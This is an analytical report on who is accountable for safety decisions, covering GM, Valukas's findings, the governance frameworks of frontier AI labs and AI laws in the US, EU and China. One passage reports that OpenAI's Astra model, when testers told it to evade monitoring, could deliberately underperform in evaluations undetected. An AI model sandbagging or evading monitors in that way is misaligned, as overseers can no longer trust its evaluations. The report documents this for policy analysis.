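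There was therefore a document with an executive's name on it, but it recorded only the conclusion, not the argument before it. Vaughan is perhaps generous to the NASA managers who heard the engineers' objection and did not pass it on. They may have believed they were following normal procedure, but they still chose what to tell their superiors.

Something similar may have happened after OpenAI first saw the agents' message board in May 2026. In July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not understand what the message board meant.

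### Choosing not to know

Information can also fail to reach senior people because they would rather not have it. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this strategic ignorance. In *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012), she examined the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of Ketek, an antibiotic later linked to liver failure. She argued that not knowing can help people and institutions deny liability after a crisis.

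The criminal law's rule on wilful blindness covers only part of this problem, because it requires deliberate steps to avoid confirming a suspicion. An executive who asks for one-page summaries has an innocent reason: he has too many 90-page reports to read. The summaries may also leave out the one paragraph that would oblige him to act. A case study can show that somebody benefited from not knowing, but rarely that they planned it.

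*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007) reports a laboratory experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang. They first asked 19 people to choose between getting $6 while a stranger got $1, and getting $5 each. Fourteen chose the equal split. Another 32 people could also take $6 or $5, but did not know what the stranger would get. The stranger's amounts might be the same as before, or the $6 option might be better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button.

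Fourteen of the 32 did not click. For 16 of the 32, the hidden amounts were the same as in the first version, and only six of these people chose the equal split. The groups were tiny, so the exact proportions don't mean much. But the information was free and took a second to get, so being too busy doesn't plausibly explain why people didn't click. Some participants apparently preferred to take the $6 without finding out whether it hurt anyone.

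### Committees that agree without deciding

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars with a faulty ignition switch, more than a decade after its staff first noticed the problem. The board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate subcommittee that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents.

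GM's ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock could move it out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine, power steering and power brakes and disabling the airbags. An engineer, Raymond DeGiorgio, had approved the switch although it fell far below GM's specification. In 2006, he approved a stronger one without changing the part number. GM's internal investigators therefore believed that old and new cars had the same switch, and could not understand why their accident figures were so different. According to Valukas, DeGiorgio later told the investigators he had never changed the switch. DeGiorgio has said that he did his job and did not lie.

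An identifiable person did these things, but it is much harder to find who decided not to repair or recall the cars over the following years.

In 2004 and 2005, GM's engineers knew that the cars could stall but did not realise that the airbags would fail too. They therefore treated stalling as a matter of customer convenience, and committees discussed whether a repair was worth the money. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a presentation to one committee on 1 March 2005 that listed two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch. The day before, GM had told dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains.

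By 2011, GM staff knew that airbags in the Cobalt were failing in a pattern and that the ignition switch might be the cause. The company's outside lawyers warned that it might have to pay punitive damages for doing nothing. From 2012, GM brought in three senior managers to speed up the investigation, but they mostly held more meetings and referred the matter to other groups. In 2013, an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took two switches apart and saw that they differed. GM did not recall the car for another ten months.

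Witnesses repeatedly told Valukas that they had raised the problem and proposed a solution, but that the solution never got past a committee. "No single person owned any decision," he wrote. The committees rarely kept minutes, and he often could not establish who sat on them or what they had considered.

GM staff called passing responsibility along the "GM salute", in which a person crossed their arms and pointed outwards at everybody else. Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting nods at a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. The nod makes decisions especially hard to trace, because even careful minutes would show that the whole committee had agreed to a plan that its members didn't intend to carry out.

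Some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Valukas found no lawyer who had given this instruction and no document that contained it, so the employees evidently stopped taking notes without being ordered to. He compared the supposed instruction to an urban myth. GM did, however, train staff in 2008 to write about safety more cautiously, advising them to replace "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". The GM case does not show whether AI labs would keep fewer records for similar reasons.

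Valukas worked for GM's board, and his finding that the failures came from incompetence and neglect was more convenient for the company than a finding of a cover-up would have been. In the hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Diana DeGette complained that he had singled out many individuals but nobody in high leadership. She pointed out that Barra had run global product development since 2011 and that the staff responsible for vehicle safety reported to Barra directly or through others. Barra has maintained that she did not know about the defect until around the end of 2013.

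The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, also accused Valukas of leaving out evidence about top management. Later that year, GM disclosed emails about ordering hundreds of thousands of replacement parts. The emails were from December 2013, almost two months before the recall. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Valukas's report did not include them and that the switch had by then been linked to 32 deaths.

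The emails concern the last weeks before the recall, so they do not show who let the problem continue between 2005 and 2012. They are still a reason for caution about internal inquiries, even ones with full access to company files. GM paid $900 million in 2015 to resolve a federal criminal case, and prosecutors charged no individual.

### Clear inside and confused outside

Braithwaite (1984) interviewed 131 executives in the United States, Australia, Mexico, Guatemala and the United Kingdom for *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, and found that companies could generally get clear accountability when they wanted it. They kept some records that established internally who was at fault, and others that obscured it from outsiders. Much of the apparent confusion about who decided what existed to protect people inside the company.

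This is plausible, because a company that doesn't know who is responsible for what will struggle to award bonuses or correct mistakes. Some companies had also prepared in case outsiders insisted on a name. Lexchin recounts that two of the American executives gave their job title as "vice-president responsible for going to jail".

The interviews are more than forty years old and cover one industry, so they can't establish what proportion of companies behaved this way, let alone how many frontier labs do. But they show that outsiders confused by an organisation chart shouldn't assume employees are equally confused.

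### From students to executives

The experiments on delegation, voting and ignorance show that people respond to these situations, but it is less clear how strongly executives would. Most participants were students playing anonymously for small sums. Executives deal with the same colleagues for years, have reputations to protect and can be sued. They also have good reasons to delegate, such as a shortage of time or a subordinate who knows more. Bartling and Fischbacher deliberately removed those reasons from their experiment. Their results therefore show that avoiding blame is enough to make people delegate, but not how much of the delegation in real companies it explains.

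The McShane Group, a consultancy, openly advertised interim executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership could start "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

Delegation may protect executives even better than it protected participants in the laboratory. The students who handed out punishment knew who had delegated and who had chosen, while people harmed by a company's decision usually know neither.

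Braithwaite describes a role-playing study in which a researcher named Armstrong asked almost two thousand management students from ten countries to play directors of a drug company deciding whether to withdraw a drug that endangered lives. In 79% of the groups, the students kept selling the drug and used legal or political manoeuvres to delay a ban. The board of Upjohn, the real company on which the exercise was based, had done the same. When Armstrong asked 71 people to judge what Upjohn did, 97% called it socially irresponsible.

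In this case, students playing directors behaved much like actual directors. This does not prove that deciding as a group made them behave worse, because a student deciding alone as chief executive might also have kept selling the drug. Many psychological studies have found that groups take more risks than their members would individually, but Braithwaite notes that this is far from universal. When caution is the more socially desirable choice, discussion can make a group more careful.

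The experiments are good evidence that people feel less responsible when they share a decision or can choose to stay ignorant. But they are a poor basis for predicting how often a lab executive will take advantage of this, and it would be a mistake to apply a figure such as the threefold rise in delegation to labs.

### Designed or merely grown

A company can blur responsibility on purpose, for example by keeping a second set of records for outsiders or by telling staff not to send test results to an executive. Responsibility can also blur gradually as a company adds committees, splits up technical work and shortens reports for busy people. The two cases can look the same to a regulator, who could tell them apart by asking employees separately who made a particular decision. If they quickly give the same name, the company knows the answer and has not told outsiders. If they give different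 names or none, it probably doesn't know.

Many cases will be partly accidental and partly deliberate. GM's committees seem to have multiplied without anyone planning to hide decisions in them, but the unchanged part number concealed a specific fact. The habit of not taking notes falls in between. Nobody appears to have ordered it, but people followed it because they thought it would protect the company.

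The distinction matters because the remedies are different. If a company already knows who decided, regulators need the power to obtain its internal records and question its staff, and a penalty for withholding evidence. Making it publish a clearer organisation chart would achieve little. *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022) builds on the legal scholar Brent Fisse's principle that everyone responsible should be held to account, including executives, parts of the company and outside firms such as auditors. Applying this principle requires being able to identify them.

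If a company does not know who made a decision, a subpoena cannot reveal it. The company has to assign each decision to an owner before anybody makes it, record who attended and who objected, and set a date by which an unresolved safety problem goes to someone who must decide. Harsher penalties alone might make matters worse by giving people another reason to leave decisions to a committee.

OpenAI's promised rules on stopping and restarting runs are meant to fix responsibility that has become unclear by accident. They would not address California's allegation that the company provided little in response to the state's subpoenas. If that allegation is true, investigators also need access to what OpenAI's staff already know.

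## Who makes safety decisions at frontier labs today, as far as the public record shows?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer decide together whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the decision or delegates it. Other large labs have published less about this, and it is hard to tell from Google DeepMind's or xAI's safety framework which executive has the final word.

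A lab might not follow its published framework, or might have clearer rules that it keeps private.

### Anthropic

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Staff experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release based on it.

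The policy gives the officer's title but not a name. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, had taken the post, so outsiders could identify both decision-makers. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the two, and it does not mention either delegating the decision.

After approving a report, the two officers share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect some of the directors. Normally neither has to approve it, but both must if an argument about what Anthropic calls marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The argument is that Anthropic's models add little danger because competitors' models would pose much of it anyway.

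GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 version, describes the exception as covering any decision based partly on marginal risk. The current wording covers only decisions in which the marginal risk argument played a major role, and it does not specify who judges whether that condition is met. Presumably the two officers do, and they could avoid a second vote by concluding that it is not.

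Risk Reports are also separate from release decisions, because Anthropic does not publish one with every new model. The Responsible Scaling Officer separately approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions". If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. The next Risk Report must also explain how Anthropic made certain decisions to use models inside the company and whether those decisions still seem reasonable. This is useful because outsiders rarely hear about internal use, but Anthropic does not have to identify who made the decisions.

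Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and a board member receives any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). At least 200 employees must receive the full report, whereas until July all staff with regular clearance did.

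### OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident left decisions to "OpenAI leadership" without explaining who that was. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the term as "the CEO or a person designated by them", so one person makes the final decision on a release and accepts whatever risk remains. The framework's decision-making rules do not limit whom the CEO may designate, or require OpenAI to record or announce the choice.

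The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI staff, advises on these decisions. It reviews a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it, then makes a recommendation. Members serve one-year terms, and the chair makes the final decisions within the group. OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether to follow the recommendation, appoints all the members, including the chair, and can also decide without consulting the group.

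OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning. For major deployments, it also promises to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision". It makes no specific promise to record the chief executive's reasons. If he overruled the group, the file might contain only the group's argument.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from him. Altman was one of the four directors who led the committee when it was set up (OpenAI, 2024), so he helped oversee decisions he was also responsible for making. He left the committee later in 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it. The committee belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation but also oversees safety at OpenAI Group PBC. Its newest member, according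 to the OpenAI Foundation, is Paul Christiano, who has evaluated frontier models for the US government.

It is not entirely clear whether the committee can stop a release by itself. The *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, gives the board the power to reverse a decision. But the news agency UNB, drawing on an Associated Press interview with Kolter, reports that the committee can halt the release of any model it considers unsafe. The difference may reflect commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. In the interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee also approves the criteria that models must meet before launch, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

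In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The section "Allocation of responsibility for risk management" makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. The section refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for how OpenAI decides on deployments.

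The new framework lists the people who may propose changes to its text, including the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer and the General Counsel, but it has no such list for decisions about models. It puts OpenAI's lawyers in charge of the process for changing the text.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. An investigator could later compare those changes with what happened. But the framework doesn't require anyone to sign the justification.

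### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve AI companies. The study comes from SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. For these five labs, it covers versions from 2025.

Google DeepMind has become less specific about who reviews safety decisions. Version 2 of its framework named three internal councils that might do so, including an AGI Safety Council and a Google-wide compliance council. Version 3, from September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It is already hard for outsiders to question a named council about a decision, and the change makes it harder because they don't know which body's minutes to request.

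xAI's decision rules were also vague. The company changed many promises in its framework between February and August 2025, replacing "would" with "may". For example, it had committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but now only says that it may do so.

Microsoft was clearer, leaving the final decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme or their delegates. Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score of any company for assigning ownership of risks. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework does not clearly define that person's duties.

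At Amazon, the team that tests a model must report any result above a danger threshold to the senior vice-president responsible for developing the model, the Chief Security Officer and a company lawyer. This would help an investigator establish who knew about a problem, but not which of them, if any, approved the release. Meta's framework refers to a leadership team without identifying its members.

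The table describes Anthropic's 2026 policy, both of OpenAI's current frameworks, and the other labs' 2025 versions. The scores in the last column come from Stelling and colleagues and apply to the earlier versions for every lab.

| Lab | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can block it | What the lab writes down | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts and internal reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Risk Report, including reasons for going ahead | 49% |
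| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or anyone he designates | Board | Advisory group's reasoning, and a justification for accepting the risk | 35% |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | No clear board role | Capabilities, evaluations and risk rating | 25% |
| Amazon | Team that tests the model | Senior leadership | No clear board role | Report on results above a danger threshold | 21% |
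| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | No clear board role | No set report to management | 16% |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | No clear board role | Documentation for each model | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | An "appropriate governance function" | No clear board role | Safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptable | 12% |

Two smaller companies have more precise rules. The framework of G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, lists the posts on its four-person governance board: the general counsel, the head of technology risk and two officials in charge of responsible AI. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions to its board of directors or the board's risk committee. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may find such promises easier to make, because they face less pressure to carry them out.

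### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median for governance, which covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency, was 20%. A company that matched the best governance promise any of the twelve made on each criterion would have scored 75%.

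Several of the lowest governance scores were for roles that banks have had for years. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and no other company scored above 25%. Anthropic lost marks because its framework did not make clear whether the officer makes risky decisions or checks other people's. This is still unclear, because the current policy has the officer both approve deployments and oversee compliance.

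OpenAI scored zero for having a risk officer although its framework gives the final decision to the chief executive, so a zero on this criterion does not mean that nobody is in charge. Two other criteria are more informative for tracing decisions. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for having a procedure for deciding whether to proceed with a model, but nine scored 25% or less for identifying who owns each risk. This suggests that labs have done more to describe the steps before a decision than to identify who is responsible for it.

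The scores measure only what companies have published. Google DeepMind, which scored 12%, may well have stricter internal rules than its framework shows. The scoring also involves judgement, and other reviewers have used looser tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists accountability as present in all twelve frameworks, but it counts any company that says it intends to set up some form of oversight.

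Several frameworks have changed since the scoring. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, and has revised the policy four times since. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining that change at length, unlike some other labs that had weakened their promises. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new set of capability levels to its framework in April 2026. OpenAI published its second framework in May and promised in August to revise its first.

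### How OpenAI described its decisions on Astra

OpenAI made a series of difficult safety decisions in August and September 2026 about GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It published several statements that describe the dates and tests in detail but nearly always use "we" for whoever made each decision.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. Critical is the highest danger level in its *Preparedness Framework*, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August it was still promising an update, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite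 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When it published that document on 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI did not identify who had checked that the run met the requirements or who had approved the restart.

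The August statement included a new rule for stopping work. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, "those teams are expected to pause the activity". This is an improvement on June, when on-call staff could let a suspicious run continue. But the rule gives the job to three teams, and each could assume that another will do it. It also doesn't cover who may restart the activity.

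OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledged that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors. When testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that the model was more inclined to break security rules in general, and added monitoring for outside users.

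If OpenAI followed its own framework, Altman or someone he had designated accepted the remaining risk on the company's behalf. The statements of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September don't mention him, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. OpenAI may have recorded their roles internally, and companies normally write announcements as "we", but an outsider can't tell from these statements whether the advisory group recommended the release.

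### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI and Microsoft used to have a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before release. The best-known dispute about its role concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described the dispute in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman. By her account, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's legal department had said the model did not need the board's review. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who told her he had not said that.

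Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, included the exchange in a document he gave the independent directors shortly before they dismissed Altman that November. Altman returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

These are allegations, and Sutskever's sworn testimony supports them only indirectly. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he had written a document for the directors and that most of its screenshots came from Murati. He added that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters. His testimony helps establish what the directors received, but he did not witness what the lawyer told Altman.

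The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, cited the review in response to Toner. OpenAI has not published the full report, and the summary does not address whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review.

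The model may not have needed a review, and Altman may have misunderstood what a lawyer had told him. A written rule on which updates required review and a short note from the lawyer would have settled both questions.

The evidence is firmer for an earlier case. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, through Bing, without waiting for the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Its confirmation established that the companies had skipped a review, but not which executive had allowed it.

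### Lawsuits that name executives

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. They allege that Altman brought forward the May 2024 launch of an earlier model, GPT-4o, to get ahead of Google, and that this cut months of planned safety testing to a week. They also allege that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. It argued in its court response that Raine had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

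Independent reporting partly supports the claim that OpenAI hurried. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that employees had complained of having to squeeze the testing into a week. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. These complaints do not establish that Altman overruled anyone.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI named Altman in November 2025, as did Florida's civil case in June 2026. Plaintiffs have also sued executives at a smaller company. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using Character.AI's chatbots, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the founders had left Google to launch technology that Google considered too dangerous to release. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right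 to free speech protected its chatbots' output, and Google said it had played no part in designing or managing them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial examined either founder's decisions.

OpenAI's framework could help the plaintiffs suing Altman with part of their case, because it shows that the chief executive has authority over releases unless he delegates it. A company by-law similarly helped prosecutors show that John Park was responsible for his warehouses. To prove that Altman overruled his staff, the plaintiffs would still need messages, minutes or a witness.

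## What do AI laws and agreements require labs to write down, and who must sign?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes large AI companies publish a safety framework. None of these laws requires an executive to sign the framework or the decision to release a model. The European Union's code of practice does more to divide responsibility among executives, but it is voluntary. Chinese law requires companies to put particular people in charge of security and lets regulators fine them, although it mainly concerns data, networks and illegal content.

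| Rules | What the lab must write | Must it designate a senior person? | Who must certify it | Who pays a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework, report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | No | Nobody | The company: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus a registration statement | No, only three contacts | Nobody | The company: up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
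| Illinois's SB 315 | The same as New York, plus an outside audit report | Not expressly | The outside auditor | The company: same limits as New York |
| EU code of practice | Framework, report on each model, key decisions about risk | Yes, under the code's recommended arrangement | Nobody | The company, under the EU's AI Act |
| China's security and data laws | Security procedures and assessments | Yes | Three people, under 2024 guidance on chatbots | The company and responsible individuals |

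### California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It concerns catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must describe how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. With each new model, it must publish a summary of the assessments and their results. It does not have to record who reviewed those results and judged them good enough.

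The company must also follow its own framework, so a published rule about who decides is enforceable. If OpenAI released a model with approval from someone its chief executive had not designated, it would violate its *Preparedness Framework* and possibly state law. Because a lab can't violate a rule it never published, this requirement gives labs a reason to be vague about who decides.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The report form covers the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not who was in charge. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control.

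SB 53 is more helpful for establishing what executives knew. Large developers must let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses of wrongdoing. An executive who received a warning this way would find it hard to claim later that nobody had told them.

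So far, though, evidence about OpenAI's executives has come from the press. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report based on company emails. According to that report, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in, and executives called for faster model testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to publish those emails or give them to the state.

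In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have made labs designate senior staff responsible for compliance and send the attorney general an annual statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Before passing the bill, they removed language that exposed the signer to prosecution for perjury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The later SB 53 left out the signature requirement, although Newsom had not objected to it.

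### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Each large developer must also register with a new state office and name three contacts for officials. The first is responsible for receiving official inquiries, and could be a junior lawyer with no authority over any model.

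The important names required at registration are those of the lab's owners. A privately held lab must name everyone who owns 5% or more. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, may have nobody to declare.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required labs to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but the final version does not. It also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. One clause preserves a lab's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm.

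New York might one day require labs to report the name of a responsible officer. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office has power to make rules. The Act lets it consider further reporting requirements.

Of the three state laws, Illinois's focuses most on who is in charge. The state's House of Representatives passed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel".

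The law does not define internal controls (DLA Piper, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that auditors will check whether a lab has clear lines of accountability and whether the people in charge have enough authority and resources. It suggests that a lab might appoint a chief AI safety officer, give a board committee oversight of catastrophic risk, and write down how staff should escalate serious incidents.

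But this duty falls on the auditor. An auditor who found no senior person in charge would report it, but the lab might not have broken the law, because SB 315 does not expressly require a lab to appoint one. The lead auditor must sign the report, which is the only signature that any of the three states requires on a safety document.

The lab must publish the audit report within 30 days, but it can redact trade secrets and security details. It can also stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. The lab must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so a later investigator would at least know what to ask for.

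### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can meet these duties by following the code of practice or in another way, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

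Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a commitment to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at every level of the company. Signatories can choose their own structure, but the Commission will presume that they have met this part of the commitment if they adopt the following one:

- **Oversight.** A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
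- **Ownership.** The executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their own work creates, and assign parts of that job to managers below them.
- **Monitoring.** A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and checks on them. This person cannot also run research or product development.
- **Assurance.** An internal or outside auditor tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

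An investigator could use this structure to work out which executive should have dealt with a problem. Some labs would also have to separate jobs they have combined. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, was also its chief science officer when he took the post. He could own risks under the recommended structure, but someone else would have to do the monitoring.

Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions they make in assessing and reducing risks, and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. But the code does not require the record to identify who made a decision or who disagreed with it. Signatories must keep documentation on each model for at least ten years after it goes on the market. None of the state laws has a comparable duty to record decisions.

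A company can describe its responsibilities in fairly general terms. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, has a section on defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. OpenAI's equivalent section names subsidiaries but no people.

The Commission can fine a company that breaks these duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act provides no equivalent fine for the company's executives.

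### China

China has no single law on frontier models. AI companies there follow the same cybersecurity and data laws as other internet firms, along with rules for online services that generate content.

The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to appoint a person responsible for network security. Under regulations that took effect in January 2025, companies holding data that the state classes as important must choose a data security head from their senior management. That person can report directly to regulators.

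China's cybersecurity standards committee also called for signatures in technical guidance published in 2024. When a company assessed the security of its own generative AI service, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment, and the person in charge of checking its legality were to sign the report. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. The guidance mostly covered what a chatbot might write. Its 31 listed risks include undermining state power, discrimination and infringing business secrets, but not losing control of a model.

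In July 2022, Chinese regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking the country's data laws. They also fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 1 million yuan on individuals responsible for the most serious failures.

The Didi fines show that a regulator can fine executives without tracing specific decisions to them. The regulator held Cheng and Liu responsible as the people in charge and did not publish which decisions each of them had made.

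### Proposals in Congress and Florida

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would create federal rules for frontier developers. It would require an annual audit much like Illinois's. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an assessment from a licensed outside organisation at least every six months. The organisation's lead partner would have to certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material. The developer would have to respond in writing, but none of its officers would have to sign.

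Under the bill, an executive could go to prison only for defying an order from the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violated such an order, or wilfully directed someone else to violate it, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. This would cover a chief executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running, but not the earlier decision to build or release the model, however reckless, because no order would have existed then.

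The bill would require the Secretary to put in writing the factual basis and main reasons for a final order stopping a model, but it would not require the executive who released the model to keep a record of that decision.

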